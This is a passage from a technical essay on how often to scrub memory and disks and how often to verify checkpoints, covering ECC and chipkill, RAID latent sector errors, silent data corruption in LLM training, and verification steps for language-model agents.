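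Shorter scrub intervals would not lower that number. These faults bypass the protection that redundancy gives against independent faults, as common-cause faults do when they disable two shutdown valves at once. Unlike the valve faults, they can do irreversible damage before any check, because the original data may no longer be recoverable.

The remedy is a stronger code called chipkill, or single-device data correction, which arranges the bits of each word so that the controller can reconstruct everything that one failed chip contributed. Sridharan and Liberty found that it reduced uncorrected errors on Jaguar by a factor of 42 compared with SEC-DED. Beigi and colleagues estimate that with chipkill, no fault confined to a single DDR4 or DDR5 chip would cause an uncorrectable error. Chipkill requires extra hardware, and Woo and colleagues describe DDR5 modules that need two additional chips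 for every eight that store data.

Even with chipkill, scrubbing is still useful for finding permanent faults, though it can't repair them. Suppose one of a module's 18 chips fails completely. The code can still reconstruct the data, but a fault in any of the other 17 chips may now cause an uncorrectable error. At Jaguar's overall rate of 66 faults per billion hours per chip, the chance of a second fault is about 1% over a year. A daily scrub finds the first failure within 24 hours, even if no program uses the damaged area, but the danger lasts until someone replaces the module. If the replacement takes weeks, scrubbing every hour instead of every day makes little difference. Jaguar's operators waited even longer, replacing a module only after its first uncorrected error.

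### DDR5 and current servers

Errors can accumulate in two places in DDR5 memory. The code inside each chip adds 8 check bits to every 128 data bits and can correct one flipped bit. The memory controller applies a second code across the data from all the chips. Because the inner code doesn't repair the stored word on an ordinary read, DDR5 includes a function called error check and scrub. Woo and colleagues explain that it corrects single-bit errors during refreshes, when the chip routinely renews the charge in its cells.

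If two flips do accumulate in one inner word, the chip's code may flip a healthy bit and create a third error. *Cerberus* (Kim et al.) cites an estimate that a simple inner code does this to about 45% of double errors. A controller using SEC-DED then misidentifies about 55% of those triple errors as single errors, so about a quarter of double errors would become silent corruption. DDR5 reduces the problem by requiring that these wrong corrections stay within a small region of the chip, where a strong outer code can repair them.

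The controller still needs to make patrol passes to clear errors too large for the inner code, but these use little bandwidth or power. Woo and colleagues calculate that one pass a day over a one-TiB DDR5 memory channel moves two TiB of data, because the controller both reads and writes every word. This takes 25.5 megabytes per second, or 0.057% of the channel's peak bandwidth and memory power. An hourly pass would take about 1.4%. *Self-Managing DRAM* proposes letting chips do more of their own scrubbing, which saves the energy of moving data to and from the controller. The two kinds of scrubbing work best together, because the controller usually has the stronger code.

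A daily pass uses so few resources that it is easy to justify even if it prevents few double flips. The case for scrubbing much more often is strongest when someone causes faults deliberately. In a RowHammer attack, a program activates one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Woo and colleagues propose rearranging the rows in each chip so that one successful attack damages only one chip's share of any word, which chipkill can correct. An attacker must then succeed twice against the same word before a read or a patrol pass repairs the first damage.

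The simulations compare passes every hour, every six hours and every day, and more frequent passes give better protection. But if protective refreshes are infrequent, a continuous attack on the most vulnerable chips is likely to succeed twice in less than an hour. A daily pass would usually come far too late, so the main defence has to be refreshing the threatened rows more often, which stops the bits from flipping.

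## Scrubbing disks

A hard disk stores data in small blocks called sectors. A latent sector error is an unreadable sector that goes unnoticed until something tries to read it. Scratches, smeared particles and faulty writes can cause such errors. The main danger on disks is that another drive fails before anyone has found the error, whereas memory scrubbing aims to correct one flipped bit before a second appears in the same word.

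### Rebuilding a failed drive

Storage systems usually spread data over a group of drives called a RAID array. In a RAID 5 array, each stripe has one block on every drive. One of those blocks holds parity, which lets the controller work out any single missing block. When a drive fails, the controller rebuilds its contents by reading all the surviving drives. If it finds a latent error on one of them, two blocks of the same stripe are missing, and the data in them is lost. RAID 6 arrays have a second parity block per stripe, so they can recover the data even when one drive has failed and another has a latent error.

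Latent errors do little harm as long as every drive works. In an array of five one-terabyte drives, each drive would need at least 495 bad blocks before the chance of two in the same stripe reached 1% (Pâris, Amer and colleagues, 2009, *Evaluating the Impact of Irrecoverable Read Errors on Disk Array Reliability*).

Suppose that drives fail at a rate λ, that a clean drive develops latent errors at a rate λ′, and that the scrubber reads every drive once every T hours. Each drive then has undetected errors for a fraction λ′T/2 of the time. In a RAID 5 array of N drives, rebuilds occur at a rate Nλ and depend on N − 1 survivors, so the array loses data to latent errors at a rate of about

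Nλ × (N − 1)λ′T/2

Pâris and colleagues use a λ of one failure per 100,000 hours and a λ′ of 1.294% per year. For five drives, the formula gives:

| Scrub interval | Chance that a rebuild meets a latent error | Mean time between such losses |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 2.6% | 88 years |
| A month | 0.22% | 1,060 years |
| Two weeks | 0.10% | 2,300 years |

Scrubbing can't prevent a second drive from failing during the rebuild. If a rebuild takes R hours, the chance of a second failure is (N − 1)λR. This equals the chance of meeting a latent error when the scrub interval T is 2λR/λ′, or about 13.5 times R. For a one-day rebuild, that is roughly two weeks, a common scrub interval. At shorter intervals, second failures cause most of the remaining losses, and scrubbing more often helps little.

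If scanning one drive costs c and losing data costs M, the best interval between scans is √(2c/((N − 1)λλ′M)). Larger arrays therefore need more frequent scans, whereas the best interval for memory does not depend on its size.

Pâris and colleagues modelled three arrays in more detail, with repair times from half a day to a week. The table shows how much the mean time to data loss rose when scans were monthly instead of yearly.

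| Array | Increase | New value as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Two mirrored drives | 300% to 800% | 4 to 9 |
| RAID 5, five drives | 248% to 630% | 3.5 to 7.3 |
| RAID 6, six drives | 597% to 987% | 7 to 10.9 |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 300% to 980%, but the detailed result for RAID 5 starts lower. Scanning 12 times as often can multiply the mean time to data loss by at most about 12. Slow repairs reduce the gain because second failures then cause more of the losses. Mean time to data loss also treats one unreadable block and a whole lost array the same, so an owner who can tolerate losing a single block gains less from scrubbing than these percentages suggest.

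### Field data on clustered errors

The value of λ′ comes from *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2007), which covered 1.53 million drives in storage systems made by NetApp. Over 32 months, 3.45% of the drives developed latent sector errors. The systems typically scrubbed their drives every two weeks, and scrubbing found more than 60% of the errors before any program encountered them.

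Programs find errors sooner in data that they use often. *A Hierarchical Approach for Dependability Analysis of a Commercial Cache-Based RAID Storage* (2007) models a system in which faulty tracks accumulate on the disks but not in the cache, which programs access every five milliseconds on average. It concludes that the disks need more frequent scrubbing than the cache.

*Understanding Latent Sector Errors and How to Protect Against Them* (Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, 2010) analysed 47,128 of the NetApp drives that had at least one error. In the year after the first error, 55% to 85% of drives, depending on the type of disk, had all their errors within one two-week period. Between 20% and 60% of errors had another error within ten sectors. This suggests that one event, such as a scratch, usually causes most of a drive's errors. The formula for rebuilds still works because λ′ counts drives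 that develop errors, not individual bad sectors.

Clustering does weaken another form of protection, redundancy within a single disk. In the simplest version, the drive stores one parity sector for every eight data sectors and can recover one bad sector in each group of nine. Schroeder and colleagues applied this scheme to the recorded errors. About a quarter of the affected drives, and nearly half for some types of disk, still had a group with two or more bad sectors. Even one parity sector for every data sector, which halves the drive's capacity, left 15% of these drives with errors they could not correct.

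Faster scrubbing would seldom have helped these drives. In more than 90% of the groups with several errors, the second error was found in the same two-week scan as the first, and both probably occurred at the same time. A stronger code is the effective remedy, as it is for memory faults that corrupt several bits at once. A code with two parity sectors for every 16 data sectors uses the same share of the disk as the simplest scheme, but it can recover any two bad sectors in a group and halved nearly every measure of loss.

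A simpler scheme, which interleaves parity groups so that neighbouring sectors belong to different groups, did worse than its designers had predicted. It needed segments of about 56 data sectors and seven parity sectors to match the 16-sector code. The designers had assumed that separate bursts of errors were independent and that long bursts were very rare, but neither assumption held in the field data.

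### Staggered scans

A conventional scrubber reads a disk from beginning to end. Oprea and Juels (2010), in *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing*, proposed an order that takes advantage of the way latent errors cluster. They divide the disk into 128-megabyte regions and each region into one-megabyte segments. The scrubber reads the first segment of every region, then the second segment of every region, and so on. In a two-week pass, it has sampled every region after about 2.6 hours. When it finds an error, it immediately reads the surrounding area.

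If a scratch damages k segments scattered at random within one region, a staggered scan reaches the first of them after about T/(k + 1) on average, while a conventional scan takes about T/2. Staggering therefore doesn't help if the scratch damages only one segment, but it halves the wait if the scratch damages three.

Schroeder and colleagues compared five scrubbing schedules on the NetApp data:

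- A conventional scan at a steady rate.
- A conventional scan that speeds up near any error it finds.
- A conventional scan that speeds up for the rest of the disk after an error.
- A staggered scan.
- A staggered scan that speeds up within the affected region.

The two staggered schedules reduced the mean time to detection by 10% to 20% at intervals of one to two weeks. The largest reported reduction was 40%. Speeding up a conventional scan made almost no difference, because the scrubber was about to read the neighbouring sectors anyway.

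These gains depend on when the errors arose, but the data show only when the systems found them. If the errors in each two-week period arose independently, which Schroeder and colleagues consider unlikely, staggering would save only 2% to 5%. If errors found close together arose together, the gains are at least as large as in the main comparison. One likely reason they are not larger is that many clusters are only a few kilobytes wide, so they fit within a single segment.

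Staggered scrubbing has to move the disk's head each time it jumps to another region. Oprea and Juels found that this made reads of 32 or 64 kilobytes five to eight times slower, but added only about 2% to the time for one-megabyte reads. Amvrosiadis, Oprea and Schroeder (2012), in *Practical Scrubbing*, built both kinds of scrubber into Linux. With 128 or more regions, the staggered scrubber was at least as fast as the conventional one, even with 64-kilobyte requests. The conventional scrubber has to wait for almost a full turn of the disk between blocks, because the start of the next block has already passed under the head by the time the drive reports that the last one is sound. Even so, staggered scrubbing was not used in practice at the time.

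### Mean latent error time

Oprea and Juels also introduced a measure for comparing schedules, the mean latent error time, which is the average fraction of a drive's operating time during which it has at least one undetected latent error. It corresponds to the average unavailability of a safety valve. With the NetApp error rate and a scan every two weeks, λ′T/2 is about 0.00025, or roughly two hours per drive per year.

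Oprea and Juels used the measure in a simulation of 100,000 drives of 500 gigabytes over 24 months. Some errors came with age, at rates they read off the graphs in the NetApp study. Others came from wear, after a drive had read and written a certain amount of data, which averaged between 10 and 1,000 terabytes depending on the run. The wear caused by a read also varied, from a ninth of that caused by a write to the same amount. Each initial error could set off a cluster of others nearby.

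The schedules could use four scan rates: one for the first 60 days, when errors are rarer, one from then until the first error, one just after an error, and one for the time after that. In the best schedule found for one type of drive that wears easily, the scan rate was 1 gigabyte per hour for the first 60 days and then 2 until the first error. After an error it rose to 18, enough to cover the disk in 28 hours, and later fell back to 1.

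The best combination of staggering and variable rates reduced the mean latent error time by at most 30% compared with the best conventional scan at a steady rate. Staggering accounted for about 10% on all types of drive, and variable rates for 2% to 15%. Compared with common schedules, which range from one scan every two days to one a month, the best combination cut the mean latent error time by a factor of 2 to 20. Most of the large gains therefore came from choosing a suitable average rate. Operators would find this hard, because the right rate depends on wear figures that manufacturers don't always publish.

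### Wear from scrubbing

In the simulation, the best scan interval was about a month for drives that wore easily and about two days for the most durable drives. This result depends on how scans wear the drive. If each scan had the same small chance of causing an error, regardless of the drive's history, scanning less often would not reduce the share of time the drive spends with such errors, just as testing less often does not reduce the share of time that valves are left shut after a test.

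Oprea and Juels instead assume that wear builds up towards a threshold. For drives with an average threshold of 100 terabytes, the best steady rate ranged from 2 to 17.5 gigabytes per hour, depending on how much wear a read causes. These rates all cause nearly the same total wear over the 24 months, equivalent to writing 31 to 35 terabytes. The best rate is probably the fastest one at which very few drives reach their first wear error before the simulation ends. It would probably be lower for drives that stay in service for five years.

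There is little evidence that reading causes much wear in real drives. Schroeder and colleagues examined two years of data from five groups of more than 50,000 Google drives each and found no correlation between the number of reads or writes and the number of latent errors. Most known causes of these errors either involve writing or can occur whenever the disk is spinning. Schroeder and colleagues were still reluctant to assume that scrubbing has no effect.

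Gray and van Ingen (2007), in *Empirical Measurements of Disk Failure Rates and Error Rates*, moved two petabytes of data through inexpensive hardware and saw five read errors. At the advertised rate of one error per 10 terabytes, they would have seen about 200. Even if reading had caused all five, the rate would be one per 400 terabytes. In the simulation, a full scan every one to three days works best for drives close to that level of durability.

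### Slowing down other work

A disk can serve only one request at a time, so a program may have to wait while the scrubber finishes a read. Amvrosiadis and colleagues measured this delay with a test program that read data in long runs and paused for 100 milliseconds on average between requests. They gave the scrubber the lowest priority, so under Linux it could start only after the disk had been idle for at least 10 milliseconds. The program's throughput still fell by 20.6%. A fixed pause of 16 milliseconds between scrub requests nearly removed the slowdown, but cut the scrubber's speed from about 9 megabytes per second to 3.

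They then looked for a better rule in recordings of real disk activity. Typically, more than 80% of a disk's idle time fell within fewer than 15% of its idle periods. The longer a disk had been idle, the longer it was likely to stay idle. A scrubber should therefore wait until the disk has been idle for a set time, then scrub without pausing until another request arrives. This rule did better than a statistical model that predicted the length of each idle period from earlier ones.

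On four of the recordings, scrubbers using this rule ran at 39 to 74 megabytes per second while delaying requests by an average of one millisecond. The standard low-priority method ran at 6 to 14 megabytes per second and caused average delays of 4 to 938 milliseconds. The best waiting time depends on the disk's workload and ranged from 11 to 632 milliseconds.

Scan speed matters much more for today's drives than for the 500-gigabyte drives in the simulation. *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) describes a balloon-borne physics experiment that stored its data on 22-terabyte drives. The table gives the time for one full scan at the speeds that Amvrosiadis and colleagues measured. The speeds in the first two rows come from the test program, and the rest come from the recordings.

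| Scrubbing method | Speed (megabytes per second) | 500-gigabyte drive | 22-terabyte drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause of 16 milliseconds | 3 | 1.9 days | 85 days |
| Low priority | 9.2 | 15 hours | 28 days |
| Waiting for idle time, slowest case | 39 | 3.6 hours | 6.5 days |
| Waiting for idle time, fastest case | 74 | 1.9 hours | 3.4 days |

A scrubber must also check the disk itself. Amvrosiadis and colleagues found strong evidence that two popular drive models carried out the "verify" command, which scrubbers rely on, using data in the drive's cache instead of reading the disk surface. Such a scan could report a sector as sound without testing it.

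### Recent methods and current practice

Several research groups have tried to focus scrubbing on the drives most likely to develop errors. In 2017, Mahdisoltani and colleagues used machine learning to predict sector errors in hard disks and solid-state drives, so that a scrubber could speed up when the risk was high (described in the survey *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance*, 2023). *Scrub Unleveling* (Jiang, Huang and Zhou, 2019) describes a method that combines several predictions by voting and scrubs risky disks faster than healthy ones. On field data, this method detected errors as quickly as the best earlier one with almost 32% less scrubbing.

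Keller's rule sets the frequency of checks in proportion to the square root of the current fault rate, and it gives a rough estimate of how much scrubbing a prediction can save. Suppose a predictor picks out 5% of drives, and these go on to develop half of all errors. Under Keller's rule, they are scanned about 4.4 times as often as the others. This gives the same average detection time as a uniform schedule, with 28% less scrubbing. The saving is modest because the other 95% of drives develop half of the errors and still need regular scans.

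According to a 2024 revision of the survey, Zhang and colleagues criticized earlier predictors for using a single snapshot of each drive and ignoring how its condition changed over time. Their 2020 method, Tier-Scrubbing, uses a neural network suited to sequences and concentrates on high-risk areas within each disk.

*Liquid Cloud Storage* (2017) says that most providers scrub their data but do not disclose how often. It cites a report that Dropbox scrubbed every two weeks, and that this could involve more reading than all other uses combined. Scanning a 22-terabyte drive every two weeks means reading a steady 18 megabytes per second, or about 570 terabytes a year. If reading causes even slight wear, that wear matters more on drives of this size.

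These intervals don't apply directly to solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory chips. Oprea and Juels point out that flash has very different physical characteristics and complex software that decides where data goes, so it would need its own model of errors. Flash has no moving head, so reading scattered segments should take less time than on a hard disk, but that doesn't determine how often to read them.

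Some researchers are trying to move the checking into the drive. *Revisiting Computational Storage for Data Integrity and Security* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a programmable chip inside a solid-state drive, so that less data travels to the main computer. Moving data from the flash to the chip took about as long as a conventional transfer to the computer, so the likely benefit is less work for the computer and its connections rather than faster transfers.

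## Verified checkpoints in long computations

A scrubber can recognise a damaged sector because the disk holds redundant data to compare it with. A long computation, such as a climate simulation or the training of a language model, has no stored copy of the right answer. Engineers protect it by periodically saving its whole state as a checkpoint. If something goes wrong, the computation loads a checkpoint and redoes the work since then. Saving a state and checking that it is correct both take time, so engineers must choose how often to do each.

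### Crashes and the Young/Daly interval

A crash stops the computation immediately, so nobody has to look for it. Suppose that a save takes a time C, that crashes occur at random once every μ on average, and that the computation saves its state every T. Saves then use a fraction C/T of the time. A crash is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and crashes waste a fraction T/(2μ). The total is

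C/T + T/(2μ)

and it is smallest when

T = √(2Cμ)

This is the square-root rule for hidden faults, written in different symbols. Computer scientists call it the Young/Daly interval, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who refined it in 2006. The time needed to restart does not affect the interval, because each crash adds the same restart time whatever the interval is.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a language model with 102 billion parameters in late 2025. Training had three phases, each using longer texts than the last. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, so μ was about 56.2 hours.

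| Text length (tokens) | Time per save | Actual interval | Best interval | Actual cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 seconds | 133.5 minutes | 44.9 minutes | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 seconds | 199 minutes | 59.7 minutes | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 seconds | 81.5 minutes | 58.1 minutes | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the last phase, the interval was 40% too long, but the share of time lost was only 0.1 percentage points higher than at the best interval. In the first two phases, the interval was about three times too long, which increased the share of time lost by 65% and 82%. Loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took another 33 minutes on average, or about 1% of the time at any interval.

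The best intervals in the table are probably a little too short, because the 23 abnormal endings include some runs that operators stopped just after a save. Each of these runs lost only three to six minutes of work, and counting them as crashes makes the estimate of μ too low.

### Why a check must come before each save

A silent error is a computation error that triggers no alarm. A particle strike or a defective processor can cause one. The computation continues from the wrong state and may save that state in its next checkpoint. Loading that checkpoint then restores the error.

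Keeping several old checkpoints helps only partly, because someone who notices a wrong result doesn't know when the error arose and so can't tell which checkpoints are sound. All of them may be corrupt. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2018) calculated this risk for a machine that suffers an error every 8.76 hours, detects it 17.5 minutes later on average, and keeps its last three checkpoints. They generously assumed that the operators can tell when each error arose.

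If a save takes ten minutes, the Young/Daly interval is about 100 minutes, and a ten-day job has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of losing its last sound checkpoint. If a save takes one minute, the interval falls below 35 minutes and the chance rises to about 1 in 2, because the three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, the operators would have to save only every 111 minutes, which raises the share of time wasted from under 10% to 15%.

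A check just before each save keeps latent errors out of the checkpoints. If the check passes, the state is correct, so the computation saves it and needs to keep only that checkpoint. If the check fails, the computation returns to the previous checkpoint, which passed its own check.

Let the check take a time V and find every error, and let W be the amount of work between checks. Checks and saves add (V + C)/W to each hour of useful work. An error anywhere in the segment goes unnoticed until the check at the end, so the computation loses the whole segment, and errors add W/μ. The sum is smallest when

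W = √((V + C)μ)

The factor 2 in the Young/Daly formula comes from losing half a segment on average. It disappears here because an error means losing all the work since the last verified checkpoint, just as the owner of the drifting production line in Munford's example had to scrap everything made since the last good check.

Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, consider a machine with 100,000 nodes that each suffer an error once a century, so μ is 31,536 seconds. A save (C) takes 600 seconds and a full check (V) takes 300. The best segment is 5,328 seconds, about an hour and a half, and the overhead is 33.8% of the useful work. With crashes at the same rate instead, the overhead would be only 19.5%, because crashes need no checks and destroy half as much work. Mistakenly using V + C in the Young/Daly formula would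 make the segments 41% too long but raise the overhead only to 35.8%.

Real machines suffer both crashes and silent errors. If crashes arise at a rate λ_f and silent errors at a rate λ_s, the best segment is

W = √((V + C)/(λ_s + λ_f/2))

as Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues show in *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*. They apply it to Hera, a 256-node machine with a crash every 12.2 days and a silent error every 3.4 days. A save to disk takes 300 seconds, a copy in memory takes 15.4, and they assume that a full check takes as long as a memory copy. The formula gives a segment of about 2.6 hours and an overhead of 7.1%. A planner who ignored silent errors would save only every seven hours.

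The overhead falls to about 4% if the computation treats the two kinds of error differently. A crash wipes the memory, so recovery requires a copy on disk, but after a silent error the memory still works and the computation can return to a recent copy held there. Under the best plan for Hera, the computation therefore makes frequent, quick copies in memory, each after a full check, and saves to disk only about every eight hours.

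### Several checks per save, or several saves per check

When checks are quick and saves are slow, it makes sense to check more often than to save. Suppose the computation divides each segment into k equal parts, checks after every part, and saves only after the last. If an error arises in the third part, the check at the end of that part finds it, and the computation loses three parts instead of all k. The average loss is (k + 1)/(2k) of the segment. This is the whole segment with one check and three quarters with two, and with many checks it approaches half, which is the average loss from a crash.

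The overhead is now

(kV + C)/W + (k + 1)W/(2kμ)

and the best number of checks per save is close to √(C/V). On the machine with 100,000 nodes, this is about 1.4, and one or two checks per save give the same overhead of 33.8%. If a full check took 6 seconds instead of 300, the best number would be ten. The overhead would be 21.5%, compared with 27.7% for a single check per save.

If checks take much longer than saves, the computation can save several times for each check. When a check fails, it loads the newest checkpoint and checks that, then the one before, until it finds a sound one. Aupy and colleagues found little benefit in saving more often than checking, because each rollback may need several checks. With 6-second saves and 100-second checks, the best plan is to check before every third save. With 60-second saves and 300-second checks, checking less often than every second save loses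 more time than it gains.

### Cheap checks that miss some errors

A full check may take so long that it is worth adding quicker, less reliable ones. For example, some physical simulation programs flag values that change implausibly from one step to the next. Cavelan and colleagues worked out how best to place such partial checks between checkpoints, with a full check immediately before each checkpoint so that no wrong state is saved.

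The paper's example is the machine with 100,000 nodes, with three partial checks to choose from. The table gives the best number of each check and the resulting overhead, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Partial check | Recall | Partial checks per save | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 33.8% |
| 20 seconds | 50% | 8 | 29.3% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 5 | 28.6% |
| 50 seconds | 90% | 3 | 29.3% |

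The best choice is the check with the highest value of

[r/(2 − r)] / [V/(C + V*)]

where r is the recall and V the time of the partial check, and V* is the time of the full one. The 30-second check scores 20, and the others about 15.

The best pattern has six stretches of computation. The first and last take 1,411 seconds each, and the four between them take 1,128 seconds each. A partial check follows each of the first five stretches, and a full check and a save follow the sixth. This pattern takes about one hour less for every 20 hours of useful work than using only full checks.

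The first stretch is longer because it starts from a verified state, like the first wait in Kaio and Osaki's schedules for fallible inspections. The last is longer because the check at its end catches every error.

A partial check has to be quick to be useful. On this machine, adding one with 80% recall lowers the overhead only if it takes less than 225 seconds, and one with 10% recall has to take less than about 23 seconds. As with proof tests, repeating a partial check helps only if its misses are random, which the calculation assumes.

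### Keeping unverified checkpoints

All of these patterns depend on a full check that finds every error. For most programs, the only general way to get one is replication, which means running each segment until two runs give the same result. That at least doubles the work. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that takes less computation and uses only an imperfect check. In a talk of the same title, Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues (2025) doubted that perfect checks exist for most applications.

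The method relies on errors growing. In many numerical programs, a small error spreads with each iteration, so a check that misses it at first will find it later. The method assumes that the check always finds an error within D iterations, counting the one in which it arose.

Suppose D is 11. The computation runs in segments of ten iterations, checks and saves its state after each segment, and keeps two checkpoints. When the check passes, any error from the previous segment would be at least 11 iterations old and would have shown up. The checkpoint at the end of that segment must therefore be sound, and the computation can discard the older one. When the check fails, the error may have arisen in either segment, so the computation returns to the older checkpoint and redoes both.

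Shorter segments need more checkpoints. With k checkpoints and M iterations per segment, the method works if

(k − 1)M ≥ D − 1

so segments of five iterations would need three checkpoints when D is 11.

Benoit and colleagues simulated runs of 100,000 iterations in which a save or a recovery took as long as three iterations and a check took as long as one. When errors were rare, two checkpoints and long segments worked best, and the runs typically took about half as long as with replication. When errors were frequent, more checkpoints helped. With D = 70 and an error in about one iteration in 116, the best plan kept six checkpoints, 14 iterations apart, and took 2.66 times as long as an unprotected, error-free run. Two checkpoints 70 iterations apart took about four times as long as that error-free run, and by the paper's formula, replication would take about 2.9 times as long.

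Replication performed better only when errors were about that frequent and D was around 100. The running time depended heavily on D but hardly at all on the chance that a check finds an error straight away. An operator should therefore put more effort into finding how long an error can stay hidden than measuring average recall. If D is too low, the computation may discard its last sound checkpoint, and no value of D is high enough for an error that never grows.

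The simulations also assume that the check never raises false alarms. Replication relies on two errors never producing the same wrong result. But a defective processor can make the same mistake every time, so the second run needs different hardware.

### Finding processors that compute wrongly

A processor at Meta once calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and rows went missing from a database. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate of such defects at about one in a thousand devices. Engineers had long assumed a rate of about one in a million, based on errors caused by cosmic rays.

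These defects are hard to find because whether they cause an error depends on the data, the voltage and the temperature. A processor may multiply 3 by 5 correctly but get 3 times 4 wrong. Defects can also develop with age, so a test on delivery is not enough. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on one device every day, and the calculation first failed after six months. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes a fleet in which a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines, and later tests found another 29%.

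Meta uses two kinds of test. Fleetscanner tests a machine for minutes at a time when it is already out of service for another reason, such as a software upgrade or repair. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds alongside the machine's normal work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on a large group of defects in one family of processors.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known defects found | 93% | 77% |
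| Share that only this method found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |
| Tests | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time | 4 billion seconds in total | 100 million seconds a month |

If Fleetscanner's total covers about three years, the two methods use similar amounts of machine time per month. Ripple is faster because it splits that time into tests of about 40 milliseconds that reach every machine often, while an average Fleetscanner test takes about a minute. Some defects appear only in long tests, and others only when a processor often switches between tests and normal work, so neither method can replace the other. The percentages count only defects that at least one method found, so the true coverage of both is lower.

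Dixit and colleagues did not derive these intervals from a cost formula. Fleetscanner's interval depends on how often machines need maintenance. Meta's earlier *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) considered testing on a fixed timer, for example every 15 days, but noted the high cost of taking working machines out of service. Meta (2025) reports that Fleetscanner covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple does so within days. Meta has added a third method, Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious patterns in program crashes and needs no test time. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

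### Silent errors in AI training

Training a large language model can keep thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks, and one GPU's error can spread to all of them. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six of them, or 1.4%, to silent errors, an average of one every nine days. Google's Gemini team estimated one every week or two. Errors that nobody noticed would add to these figures.

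At such rates, saves and checks need very different intervals. If a save took 30 seconds and crashes came at Llama 3's rate of one every three hours, the optimal interval between saves would be about 14 minutes. If a perfect check existed and took ten minutes, and silent errors came once every nine days, the optimal interval between checks would be six hours, and the checks and repeated work would add about 5.6% to the training time. The operators would keep the newest checkpoint to recover from crashes and the last verified one to recover from silent errors.

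No such check is available. Engineers usually watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors that normally falls during training, but it can mislead them. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small models. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word draws on the others, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. An operator watching for jumps would therefore tend to catch the less harmful errors. Query and key errors also break the assumption behind keeping unverified checkpoints, because they do not become more visible in the loss within a known time.

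The experiments corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of training steps, so they are better evidence of which errors do lasting harm than of how much harm real hardware does. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) paired real faulty machines with healthy ones for comparison and found that the effects varied between machines.

Xia and colleagues propose calculating the queries and keys twice and comparing the results, with lighter monitoring elsewhere. On models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the whole scheme added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead look for suspicious changes to the model's parameters and redo the latest training step when they find one, so an error caught this early wastes one step rather than hours of work.

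Both methods suit errors that do not recur. If a GPU is defective, repeating the calculation on it may give the same wrong answer, and restarting from a sound checkpoint only delays the next error. The training run described in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) had occasional sudden jumps in the loss, which engineers traced to a single faulty GPU. Meta's countermeasures include repeating randomly chosen training steps on different machines and stopping if the results differ. To find a machine that produces invalid numbers, Meta's engineers rerun short pieces of training on smaller and smaller groups of machines, but this fails if the error does not reappear.

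*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool has a recall of 70% in production, so a faulty machine has a 30% chance of passing. To isolate faults quickly, ByteDance removes machines from a training job in groups, for example eight at a time, even though usually only one or two are faulty.

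## How many steps a language-model agent should take between checks

A language model can make mistakes even on hardware that works perfectly, and these can build up when the model runs as an agent, working through a task in many steps. At each step the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and then reads the result. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and manages the model's memory. A wrong step often goes undetected, so the agent continues from it, much as a long computation continues from a silent error. To limit this, the harness designer can choose a number k and have a verifier check the work every k steps, sending the agent back to the last state that passed if it finds an error.

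### How long agent errors stay hidden

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task, for 10,664 runs in all. The models had to keep a ledger of account balances, track a variable through a series of assignments, apply edits to a short string, or follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. A simulator supplied every right answer, so no model had to grade the results. The first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, and the models rarely recovered from it. The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last.

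One wrong balance can make every later balance wrong, so the share of correct steps would fall even if new errors arose at a constant rate. This fall is therefore weak evidence for Mittal's view that the error rate rises during a run. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old. The paper's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. It gives a 42% chance of completing eight steps, but its average of 61% correct per step implies only 2%.

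*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault entered, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it. In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the fault entered after a median of 18% of the run, and a further 67% passed before the symptom appeared. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error was available before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

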